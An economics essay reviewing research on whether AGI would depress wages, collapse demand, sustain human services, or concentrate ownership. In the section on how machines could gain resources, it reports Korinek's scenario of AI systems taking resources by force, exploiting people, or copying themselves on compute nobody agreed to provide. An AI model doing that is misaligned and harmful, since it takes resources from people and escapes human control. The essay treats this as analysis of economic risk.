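Restrepo argues that AGI cannot leave workers as a group earning less than they did before it. Suppose some of them set up a zone without AI and worked exactly as people used to. If they could produce more there than outside it, a competitive economy would already have arranged it, so their labour must be worth at least as much outside the zone. In the example, earnings rise from half a meal per person before there was any compute to 0.83 of a meal afterwards.

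But this compares full automation with no automation. Suppose AI systems can bake but cannot yet make wine. Bread is plentiful, wine limits the economy to 100 meals, and the 100 winemakers can each earn a whole meal. When AI systems learn to make wine, that wage drops from 1 meal to 0.83. In Restrepo's model, too, workers take a sudden pay cut, possibly a large one, when a new algorithm automates the last task they could move to. In *Discussion*, their commentary on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue for this reason that workers might not gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that very rich owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid what their labour is worth.

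Restrepo also points out a more serious limit to his argument. It assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Suppose that every meal also needs a plot of land, and there are 1,000 plots. Once the economy reaches 1,000 meals, neither another winemaker nor another unit of compute would produce more meals. Competition for the plots pushes wages towards zero, and landowners receive almost all the income. Workers could still set up a zone without AI, but they would have to outbid everybody else for the land.

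Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches this conclusion with a standard production function in which scarcity takes hold more gradually. With T standing for the level of technology, it is

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour, including AI labour, K is capital, and W is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, and each measures how strongly output responds to its input. If labour and capital both grow by some factor while land stays the same, wages are multiplied by that factor raised to the power −c. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages, and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter. The decline is therefore slow if land matters little to production. Better technology can reverse it, and to keep wages level through the thousandfold expansion, technology would only have to double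 output from the same inputs.

Barnett agrees that technology could keep wages up, and he expects it to do so for many years, but he is pessimistic about the long run. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so innovation must slow down at some point. Wages would then fall as the number of AI workers rose. In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers died and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. With AI workers, the floor would instead be the cost of running an AI system, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

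Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses that don't come from the equation. The argument is much stronger for the distant future than for the next 20 years, when physical limits on technology are unlikely to matter. For that period, he relies more on the claim that AI workers will multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need.

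Below-subsistence wages would not necessarily mean starvation, since people can also live on investments, welfare or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, even expect living standards to rise sharply as wages collapse. Restrepo responds similarly to the land problem. He thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined would rise even if wages alone fell. But higher rents would not help tenants, who have to pay them.

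### Is there a hardest task?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do steadily harder tasks as technology improves. If there is a hardest task, machines can eventually do it and wages collapse, but wages can rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks.

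The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's positive wages come from much the same economics. When machines can do every task, Korinek and Suh's basic equation reduces to Y = A(K + L), with capital K in the place of compute. A worker then earns the same as one unit of capital, a fixed amount that is above zero but less than people earn while some tasks still need them. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource such as minerals, growth eventually stops and wages collapse for the reason Barnett gives. Restrepo's and Barnett's results therefore differ because they make different assumptions about whether production needs an input that neither people nor machines can make more of.

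Korinek and Suh also simulate the path to full automation. Whether full automation takes five years or 20, output grows about ten times as fast as it would if automation continued at its historical pace, and wages fall before the last task is automated. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of jobs, perhaps office work, while many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse at first because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks, then recover once the economy has built enough machines to make human labour scarce again. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that human workers had become permanently unnecessary.

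### Slow tasks and slow growth

Hard tasks could restrain growth for decades even if machines eventually master them. In the example, automating bread doubled the number of meals, and then growth stopped until AI systems could make wine. If tasks combine in fixed proportions and machines do half of them at no cost, output can at most double. If machines do 90%, it can rise at most tenfold. If moving from half to 90% took 50 years, output would grow fivefold, or about 3.3% a year, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive.

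The tasks that still need people limit growth less if more of one task can partly make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution is a common measure of how easily this happens. At an elasticity of one half, Korinek and Suh's equation lets output rise at most fourfold when machines do half the tasks and at most a hundredfold when they do 90%. Forecasts of growth under partial automation depend heavily on this elasticity.

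Thompson and colleagues give several reasons to expect slow progress. One is that somebody has to pay for the growth in compute that Restrepo takes for granted. The performance a dollar buys from ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Recent growth in compute has relied heavily on rising spending, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. Six more doublings would bring it to about 90%. For compute to double 8 to 18 more times, chips must become much cheaper or the economy much larger.

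Automation can also be possible long before it is worthwhile. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already perform, such as visual inspection. It found that human labour would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But some AI costs are falling much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests of maths, science and games has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If an AI system costs 1,000 times as much as a worker, halving its cost every year would close the gap in ten years, while a 13-fold annual fall would close it in less than three. The faster rate probably overstates how quickly workplace automation gets cheaper, because installing cameras and adapting a system to one factory's products don't get cheaper as fast as answering maths questions.

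Thompson and colleagues also doubt that constant returns to scale would hold. The model requires demand to expand evenly, but as people get richer they spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment. If customers want people to provide some of those services, labour might keep a larger share of income than Restrepo predicts.

Yet Thompson and colleagues also show that growth without human workers doesn't require AGI in Restrepo's strict sense. That kind of AGI may never arrive, since human effort is the point of sport and it is hard to imagine AI replacing athletes. For growth, AI systems only have to be able to do a set of tasks that is enough by itself to keep output rising. Growth could therefore stop depending on human workers even if people still played professional football, but not if people were still needed to repair power lines.

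## Does an economy need human buyers?

With enough compute, the economy in the bread-and-wine example could produce 100,000 meals a day for its 100 people, or 1,000 each. They could not eat that many, and anyone who owned no compute could afford little more than before. Restrepo's model describes what an economy could produce, but firms won't keep producing things they can't sell.

A popular argument holds that an automated economy must shrink. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, finds versions of it in books by two technology writers. Martin Ford wrote in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that a mass-market economy "must ultimately go into decline" once automation goes far enough, because its customers depend on jobs. Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future* that the economy shrinks when most people can't buy what technology can produce.

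### Ghost GDP

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) brought the argument to Wall Street in February 2026. It is a fictional memo from June 2028 in which firms replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and firms with weaker sales cut costs by buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the labour share falls from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini Research calls the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. It presented the memo as a scenario, not a prediction. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), the memo may have helped cause that week's fall in share prices.

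*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) defines ghost GDP as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total pay. If output grows by 3% and pay by 1%, ghost GDP is two percentage points. It is positive whenever the labour share falls, so the United States has had some in recent years while its economy kept growing. The two-point gap is income for owners, and whether demand weakens depends on what they do with it.

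Chen's model is a stress test of how far labour's share of income could fall. If new jobs appear quickly enough, the share doesn't fall at all. If they appear more slowly, it settles at a lower level, and if AI improves fast enough, layoffs and weak sales feed each other until the share is close to zero. The tipping point is doubtful because the stability condition in the paper's main proof becomes easier to meet as AI displaces workers faster, while the argument needs it to become harder. Chen's point about who does the spending is more useful. The top fifth of US earners account for 47 to 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can already partly do. Losing those jobs would reduce sales by more than losing the same number of average-paid jobs.

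*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might automate even if they could foresee the loss of demand. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and an AI system can do her job for $30. Her employer saves $70 by replacing her. She finds other income of $30, and she would have spent half of the lost $70 on her industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by $35. If ten equal firms share the market, her employer loses only $3.50 of these sales and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates, whatever the others do. With these figures for pay, costs and spending, firms in a market with many competitors automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

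Some automation still benefits the firms as a group, since each replacement saves $70 and costs them $35 in sales. The problem disappears if owners spend at least half of that $70 on the industry's products. Output does not fall in the basic model either, because machines make as much as the workers did and firms sell all of it at a lower price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have shown how automation could reduce profits, but not that it would stop an economy from producing. They add that layoffs have not yet been large enough for the effect to be detectable.

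### A model of the collapse

Output does fall in Imas's model. He begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may live better than before, because fish are cheaper. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have no other work and no income. The owners still want only 200 items a day in total, so the island produces 200, although its machines could make 10,000.

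The model assumes that firms make only what people want to buy. Some consumption depends on current income, and the rest, which Imas calls baseline consumption, does not. Output is then

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − m)

where m is the part of each extra dollar of income that people spend, averaged over workers and owners. Workers spend 0.90 of each extra dollar and owners 0.20. With a labour share of 0.60 and baseline consumption of 38,

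m = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

output = 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100

Now AGI cuts prices by 30% and the labour share to 0.05. Baseline consumption rises to 40, because people buy slightly more when goods are cheaper:

m = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235

output = 40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52

Output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before. To keep output at 100, baseline consumption would have to rise to 76.5, about twice its original level.

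Imas lets baseline consumption rise only to 40 units because he assumes satiation, the point at which people stop buying more of something however cheap it gets. His example is artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People now use much more light, but not 40,000 times as much. Satiation explains less than half of the fall in output, though. If people kept spending the same amount of money on baseline consumption, they could buy about 54 units at the lower prices, and output would still drop to 71. The larger cause is that income moves to owners, who save 80 cents of every extra dollar, and those savings sit idle in the model.

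The idea that people could have enough of everything is also a strong assumption. A household with enough light spends the money it saves on something else. Imas himself mentions air conditioning, foreign travel and video games as things earlier generations never knew they wanted, and he thinks AI could add others, such as life extension. A billionaire would probably pay almost any price for a treatment that added ten years of life.

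### Where the savings go

Owners usually lend their savings or buy shares, and firms use the money to build factories and data centres. When people save more, interest rates tend to fall, which encourages firms to borrow and invest. That investment is also demand, because firms spend the money on buildings and machines.

Imas adds this to his model. Investment makes up 15 of the original 100 units of output, leaving 85 for consumption. Of that, 62 depends on income, so baseline consumption is 23. After the labour share collapses, people with a total income of 100 would consume only 23 + 23.5 = 46.5. Investment would have to rise from 15 to 53.5 to fill the gap. If firms instead keep investing 15% of whatever they produce, and baseline consumption stays the same, output settles at

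23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

This is worse than in the version without investment, because firms with fewer customers also order fewer machines.

Whether investment could rise that far depends partly on interest rates, which can't fall much below zero because people would hold cash instead of lending at a loss. Imas calls the result a stagnation trap. In his example, cheap credit doesn't help because firms have no reason to expand when workers have no money and owners already have what they want.

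Imas nevertheless thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects automation to be gradual and people to keep some kinds of work. He also thinks new products will give owners something to buy and firms something to invest in. He expects governments to act before output falls that far, perhaps with a sovereign wealth fund that pays citizens dividends. Weak demand could still make growth slower than many forecasters expect.

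Gradual automation is the least convincing of these reasons. With baseline consumption at 40, output in his first example starts to fall, rather than collapsing, once the labour share drops below about 57%. If baseline consumption were 57, the threshold would be about 33%, and at 80 output would not fall even with no paid work. The outcome therefore depends much more on new wants and new investment than on how many jobs remain.

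Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, made a similar case against the ghost GDP scenario, summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight argues that AI lowers costs, so prices fall and people can buy more with the same money, while owners spend their profits, reinvest them or pay them in tax. He claims that a collapse would require owners to spend nothing at all. Imas's arithmetic contradicts this, since output falls to 52 even though the owners spend a fifth of their extra income. Flight's argument about investment is stronger, since he could point to the building of AI data centres, which was driving a localised boom in construction hiring in early 2026.

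Flight adds that mass automation would raise the price of compute, and that firms would stop replacing workers once compute cost more than the workers did. This would slow a spiral of layoffs, but the effect weakens as firms build more data centres.

### Too little saving

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a slower decline with almost the opposite cause. People end up saving too little to maintain the economy's machinery, whereas the owners in Imas's account save more than firms want to invest.

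In Imas's account of the model, people work when they are young and live on their savings when they are old. Some write software, which firms combine with machinery to make goods. Others provide services that need a person. When software starts to last longer, programmers at first become more valuable, so wages, saving and investment all rise. But old software accumulates and competes with the people who write new software. A chess program that already beats everybody, for example, leaves little work for chess programmers. Many programmers move into services, and wages fall in both occupations. The next generation earns and saves less, so the stock of machinery shrinks.

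In one simulation where people save relatively little, raising the durability of software from 0 to 0.7 first increases national income by 7.8%, but income then drops to 4.2% below its starting point. The capital stock falls by 65% and wages by 25%. The first generation gains, while later ones are worse off despite having better software. When people save much more, the same change in software leaves everyone permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, in *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, also find that robots are more likely to harm later generations when the saving rate is low.

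Benzell and colleagues conclude that well-designed redistribution can prevent the decline. There would be time to try it, since each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years. The decline depends on young workers' wages paying for most investment. If companies reinvest their profits directly, or AI agents do it for them, machinery can accumulate even when workers save nothing.

### Machines that produce for machines

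Companies that reinvest everything in data centres, chip factories and power stations are producing for machines. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, therefore rejects as a fallacy the idea that humans are needed to provide demand. In his description of people and machines as entities that both use resources and supply services, everything the economy produces is used, or absorbed, by one or the other:

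human absorption + machine absorption = output

Machines don't buy restaurant meals or holidays, but they use electricity, chips, cooling equipment and repairs. If an economy lost its human customers, restaurants could close while new power stations were built. Citrini Research, which joked that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, describes a scenario in which data centre spending and chip sales stay strong while the consumer economy shrinks.

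Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, used the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018 to estimate how much output humans and machines each absorb. He counted household consumption (68% of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18%) as machine absorption, and government spending (17%) as shared. The total exceeds 100% because the United States imported more than it exported. The split is crude, since investment includes new houses for people. But Korinek thinks it severely understates what AI systems absorb, because the accounts treat most of what they absorb as a running cost of making something else.

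### The absorption frontier

Korinek uses an absorption frontier to show which combinations of people and machines an economy could support indefinitely. Suppose every person and every machine needs one unit of output a year to survive or stay in repair, and a machine does four times as much work as a person. The amount of land is fixed, so doubling the work less than doubles output. With numbers chosen for illustration, Korinek's simplest production function becomes

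output = √(100 × people + 400 × machines)

Half of output goes to whoever owns the land, and the rest pays people and machines for their work. These are four points on the frontier:

| People | Machines | Output | Pay per person | People's share of land income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 133 | 67 | 200 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 0 | 400 | 400 | none | 0% |

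The first machine adds about two units of output and needs only one for upkeep, so people gain by building it. They continue to gain until there are 67 machines, when another would add no more than it needs. Korinek calls machines symbiotic with people when they raise the number of people the economy can support. If machines were only as productive as people, there would be no such stage, because each machine would take the place of one person.

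After 67 machines, more machines mean fewer people because both need land. Energy has the same effect if its supply can't grow. In the last row, output is at its highest and no people remain. Demand doesn't fall short, because the 400 machines absorb all 400 units.

The example follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that a population grows until its members have just enough to live on. Real populations need not do this, and people in rich countries have mostly used higher output to live better. The fixed supply of land matters more than this assumption. In the second row, a person needs 1 to live on and earns 0.25 from work, so the other 0.75 comes from land. In the third row, people receive just over half of the land income, and the machines' share maintains more machines.

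### How machines could gain resources

A society's position on the frontier therefore depends on who controls land and other scarce resources. Korinek describes two ways machines could gain control of more of them.

In one scenario, AI systems acquire resources without violating anyone's property rights. They might start out with some resources, or accumulate them by being more productive or more patient than people. Suppose a woman and an AI-run business each own $1 million of land that earns 5% a year. If she spends her income and the business reinvests all of its income, after 30 years the business will have about $4.3 million and she will still have $1 million. The business can then outbid her for more land.

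The other route is to take resources outside the system of property rights, by force or by using superior intelligence to exploit people. Korinek's example is a computer virus, which owns nothing and has no legal rights but copies itself using processing time and electricity that the computer's owner never agreed to provide.

In Korinek's model, if machines kept getting more productive forever, people's wages and numbers would fall towards zero unless one of three conditions held. The first is that people keep all the income beyond what machines need for upkeep, as in the second row of the table. The second is that machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into goods for people, which seems unlikely because farms and data centres both need land and energy. The third is that machines depend on something only human workers can provide, which the definition of AGI rules out.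 People's long-run survival in the model therefore depends mainly on what they own.

### Whose demand is it?

As long as people own the machines, the owners decide what the machines buy. A data centre's owner buys electricity because she expects to sell something worth more than the power. The final buyer is usually a person. For example, the data centre might process claims for an insurer, which sells policies to families. In a machine-only economy, the data centre would sell its services to power companies and chip factories, which would sell their products back to data centres.

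People could own such an economy only if they reinvested almost all of their returns. Owners who already had all the goods they wanted might shut the machines down, as on Imas's island, if they wanted nothing more. But they might keep reinvesting if they also wanted power or status, or if they simply left the money in the business, and the economy could then grow without serving anyone. Korinek regards large technology companies as forerunners of this outcome, because they absorb huge resources to improve themselves and their shareholders have little control.

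Ownership on paper may be a poor guide to who benefits. Korinek points out that the second row of the table could describe an economy where people own all the machines, or one where the machines are "emancipated but broke", free to keep what they earn but earning only enough for their upkeep. Output is divided the same way in both.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) summarises how Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition to an AI-driven economy into two stages. In the first, people earn a much smaller share of national income from work but remain the main consumers. In the second, AGI both produces and consumes. A collapse in demand is a danger mainly in the first stage, when sales still depend on households and many of them are losing their pay.

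Korinek's model can't show whether an economy would get through that stage smoothly, because it assumes that all output is absorbed, which rules out idle factories. Imas's model allows them, but only because it limits how much owners invest. So a severe recession is possible on the way to an economy that could eventually work without human buyers.

### A working economy can fail people

Korinek told the Darden School of Business that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible and would not need humans to function. He meant this as a warning, because he expects most people could fall below subsistence in such an economy unless governments act.

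Economic growth can fail to benefit workers even when nearly all the buyers are human. Lichtenberg cites the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. Imas warns against judging AI's effect on people by GDP, because losing an income can be a disaster for a family even when the economy is growing.

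If firms needed human customers, their owners would have a selfish reason to make sure people had money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that no firm would act on this reason by itself, because most of the benefit would go to its rivals, but owners as a group would gain from a rule that preserved enough of their customers' income. Once machines can replace those customers, the selfish reason disappears. Owners might still support other people out of generosity or because the law required it, but they wouldn't need to do so to keep their factories running.

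## Will people keep paying for human involvement?

A fully automated economy could function without human customers, but its owners might still want to buy things from other people. Many patients would rather hear bad news from a doctor than from a screen, and football fans may never pay as much to watch robots as they do to watch people. These services belong to the relational sector, which covers goods and services that customers value partly because a person provides them. In Restrepo's model, a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace her. That limit would not apply in the relational sector, because no amount of compute can replace a worker whose customers insist on a human.

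The coffee chain Starbucks spent years automating its shops and cutting staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas treats the reversal as an early sign that people will pay for human involvement even where machines could do the work. But Starbucks also brought back ceramic cups and better seats at the same time, so customers may have stayed because of those changes rather than the extra baristas.

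### From cheap goods to human services

Suppose a household spends $1,000 a week, $800 on goods that machines can make and $200 on services it wants from people, such as childcare and restaurant meals. AI then cuts the price of the machine-made goods by three quarters. The household can now buy everything it bought before for $400, which leaves $600. If it has little use for more machine-made goods, it might spend $100 of this on them and $500 on services from people. Human work's share of its budget would rise from 20% to 70%, even though it would also buy 50% more machine-made goods.

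This household can switch its spending because it still has its $1,000. A family that had lost its wages could not do the same, so the relational sector would depend at first on customers who own capital or keep their jobs. Imas also thinks the argument is weaker for poorer countries that depend on making goods for rich ones.

A similar shift happened in farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, though Americans eat more. As food became cheap, people spent a smaller part of their income on it, and workers moved into factories and later into services. Economists call this structural change and attribute it to a price effect, where spending shifts because some things become cheaper relative to others, and an income effect, where it shifts because people are richer and want different things.

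The price effect favours human services only while they are harder to automate than everything else. The income effect could favour them even if machines did the work equally well, provided richer people want a person to do it. Imas therefore relies mainly on the income effect. He accepts that the labour share may fall but expects it to remain substantial.

### What richer people buy

In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) used US household surveys to estimate how spending changes as people get richer. A household that spends 10% more in total spends about 3.7% more on farm products, 8.3% more on manufactured goods and 12% more on services. They then used postwar data from 39 countries to estimate how far rising incomes and changing prices could explain the movement of workers between these sectors.

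Imas cites a finding by Comin and colleagues that income effects explain over 75% of structural change. That number comes from their 2019 draft, and the 2020 draft has "over 73%". In the abstract of the 2021 published version, they attribute "the bulk" of the change to income effects and give no percentage. Price changes account for 27% of the movement between manufacturing and services that their model predicts within countries, and the 73% is the remainder. The model explains only part of the actual movement. Using a different model of demand, the economist Timo Boppart found that income and price effects were about equally large in the United States.

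What counts as a service matters more than the exact percentage. Services include mobile phone contracts and bank transfers as well as nursing, so spending can shift towards services without shifting towards human contact. Services have also needed a lot of human labour until now because machines couldn't do the work, so past spending doesn't show how many customers would have chosen a person over a machine.

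In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) used data on US household spending and found that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Economic growth should therefore raise labour's share of income. But many of these products involve workers the customer never meets or thinks about, so a rich buyer might not notice if machines took over the work.

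Labour's share of income has fallen in recent decades despite this effect. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, reads Hubmer as showing that people found new uses for capital quickly enough to outweigh richer households' taste for labour-intensive products. Imas reads the same research as evidence that demand for human work can grow while labour's share shrinks. Both readings fit the data, but Trammell's is more worrying for workers because AI should make it easier to find new uses for capital.

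### The exclusion and art experiments

In an experiment, Imas and Kristof Madarász also asked people how much they would pay for a product, and told some of them that a random group of others would not be able to buy it. Imas says this roughly doubled what people would pay for the same product. The participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, it did not suggest that the product was better. They apparently liked having something that others wanted and couldn't get.

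This desire is hard to satisfy for good because there is always someone else to compare oneself with, so it could keep rich people spending after they have enough ordinary goods. But the experiment tested exclusivity, not human involvement. A company could create exclusivity with machines alone by making one car of a particular design and destroying the plans.

In a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints that the researchers described as having more or less AI involvement, and as one of a kind or one of many. Imas reports that exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-generated work. He thinks buyers see anything an AI system makes as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

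Both percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not how much extra people pay for human work. Suppose a human-made print and an AI-made one are each worth $10 when there are many copies. If each were the only copy, the human-made print would be worth $14.40 and the AI-made one $12.10, a difference of $2.30, or 19%. In June 2026 Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that people valued a unique human-made print much more than a unique AI-made one, but he didn't say how much more. He also said the number of copies made no difference for AI-made work, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay, though he may have been simplifying.

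Art is probably the most favourable case for Imas, because collectors already care who made a picture. We can't infer from a preference for human painters that people will pay extra for a human pharmacist. The researchers also told the bidders how the prints were made, and had no reason to mislead them. In an ordinary market, sellers could earn more by passing off AI work as human, so the premium might depend on somebody checking. Imas lists certifying where things come from among the jobs that could grow.

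### How strong is the preference?

Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to predict the size of the relational sector. He wants researchers to measure, for example, what people would pay for a medical appointment run entirely by machines and what they would pay for the same appointment with a human doctor who explains the diagnosis. The difference would be the value of the doctor's presence. Repeating this for many services would show which jobs customers want humans to keep doing.

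Existing markets suggest that human involvement can either raise or lower the value of a service to customers. Trammell notes in his Forethought essay that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch chess programs, but that many passengers prefer Waymo's driverless taxis to an Uber with a driver.

The preference for human involvement could also weaken. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, even in therapy. An AI therapist could be available at any hour and remember every earlier conversation, and patients who grew up with such systems might consider it better than a human. Imas told Patel that evolution might preserve the preference for people, because those who have it are more likely to find partners and have children. But evolution takes many generations, so it would be too slow to protect the jobs of people now training as therapists.

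### A mild preference can be enough

Trammell ultimately doubts that relational work will keep the labour share high, but he begins with a strong argument that it could. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

K is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes, L is the amount of human services, and e is about 2.718. However much she consumes, machines can give her at most 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so she doesn't care much about human services. But machines can multiply and people's working hours can't. Suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. Prices follow the value of one more unit to the buyer, which gives these shares of consumer spending:

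| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In the last row, machine-made goods are so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, while an hour of human service is worth as much as before. Many growth models exclude this possibility because they combine everything the economy makes into a single product. In those models, human work keeps its share only if it is needed to make machines as well as to satisfy consumers.

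### New goods and limited time

Trammell thinks the formula goes wrong by holding the list of machine-made goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, inventors came up with new goods such as cars and smartphones. In the United States today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and pay in that sector makes up less than 0.6% of GDP. If AI systems can invent new products as well as make them, people may never tire of machine-made goods enough for the last row of the table to apply.

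Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Imas has in mind nurses, teachers, childcare workers and baristas, in sectors that employ nearly 50 million Americans. He expects AI to take over the routine parts of these jobs, such as a doctor's insurance forms, and leave the personal parts. These workers represent the sector better than singers do, but the employment figure counts whole jobs, including the routine parts. If AI did half of a teacher's work, a school could offer the same amount of personal contact with half as many teachers. Teacher employment would hold steady only if parents wanted their children to have much more contact than they get now.

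Human services also use up the customer's time. If AI-made entertainment became far more enjoyable, an evening at the theatre would mean giving up more, and some people wouldn't go even with a free ticket. This is less of a problem for childcare, which gives parents time, though a robot nanny would do that too. Rich people who want something rare can also buy beaches or historical artefacts, which require hardly any human work.

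### Who would earn the money?

A large relational sector could still pay most of its workers badly. Trammell points out that the labour share might stay above zero only because a few top entertainers earned enormous sums. A singer can stream one concert to a hundred million homes, so the most popular singers can take most of the audience. Care work should spread income more evenly, because each nurse can look after only a limited number of patients.

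But care and hospitality are where many displaced workers would look for jobs. If millions of former drivers and accountants applied, wages could fall unless demand grew as fast. Imas told Patel that when telephone exchanges automated between 1920 and 1940, the operators found other work, but at lower pay. He told Lichtenberg that whether his hopeful scenario or the worrying one came true would depend on the speed of change. A slow transition gives workers time to retrain and gives cheaper goods time to raise incomes, though the telephone operators did badly even over 20 years.

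### When owners reinvest

These arguments concern how people divide their spending between machines and other people. Owners who reinvest their income rather than spend it create little demand for human services once robots can build data centres without human help. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for more data centres. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital save more than others, so they may eventually own most of it. Imas answers that tycoons have usually wanted admiration too, and have spent money on libraries and other gifts to get it. He also expects owners to consume more if returns on investment fall. But he concedes that he has no answer if wealth becomes so concentrated that a few owners who don't behave this way control the outcome.

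The effect on labour's share of income is easy to calculate:

labour share ≤ consumption share × part of consumption spent on human services

Suppose owners reinvest 90% of output in machines, the other 10% is consumed, and 80% of consumption goes to human services. Labour then earns at most 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of output. It would probably earn less, because a restaurant with human waiters also pays for rent and electricity. Even if all consumption went to human services, labour could earn at most 10% of output. If consumption were 68% of output, as in the US accounts Korinek used, and 80% of it went to human services, the maximum would be 54%, close to the current labour share in American business.

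A labour share of 8% need not make workers poor. If output grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 53% to 8%, total pay would still rise by about half. Workers would be better off on average unless the price of something they need, such as land, rose faster than their pay. Owners also need not reinvest 90% of output for the number of machines to increase hugely. These shares measure money value, and Trammell points out that machines could get cheaper faster than they multiply. Spending on machines could then be a small part of the economy even while the number of robots grew very fast.

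### Income without control

Relational work could therefore preserve many jobs and a decent income for the people who do them, but it would do much less to preserve their influence over the rest of the economy. Power station engineers can stop factories today by going on strike. If private tutors went on strike in an automated economy, it would inconvenience families, but data centres would keep running. Imas himself notes that a tailor or teacher whose personal touch is valuable may still work for someone else's business.

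Workers could try to gain influence by saving their pay and buying capital. In the example with an 8% labour share, if they saved a quarter of their pay, which is a lot for most households, their savings would equal 2% of output. Total investment was 90% of output, so they would be buying about one in every 45 new machines.

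## Can people stay in control as owners?

Workers who can buy only one in every 45 new machines will not direct an automated economy, but people who already own machines might. Shareholders choose a company's directors whether its staff are humans or robots. If people kept the shares, the data centres and the land, they could stop working and still decide what the economy produced.

Much depends on which people own these assets. In the United States, the wealthiest 1% own 54% of household-held shares in public companies, and the poorer half own 1%, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. For the poorer half, housing makes up about half of their wealth. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is close to the worst thing to own in an automated economy, because it doesn't help to make chips or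 robots and the very rich won't want to live in it.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income coefficient would rise to 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

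### Why capital has raised wages so far

Trammell and Patel build on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth keeps concentrating unless redistribution, wars or wasteful heirs interrupt it. The rich save more of their income and earn better returns, so their fortunes grow faster. Trammell and Patel think this argument has been wrong so far, because machines have always needed workers, but will probably hold in the future.

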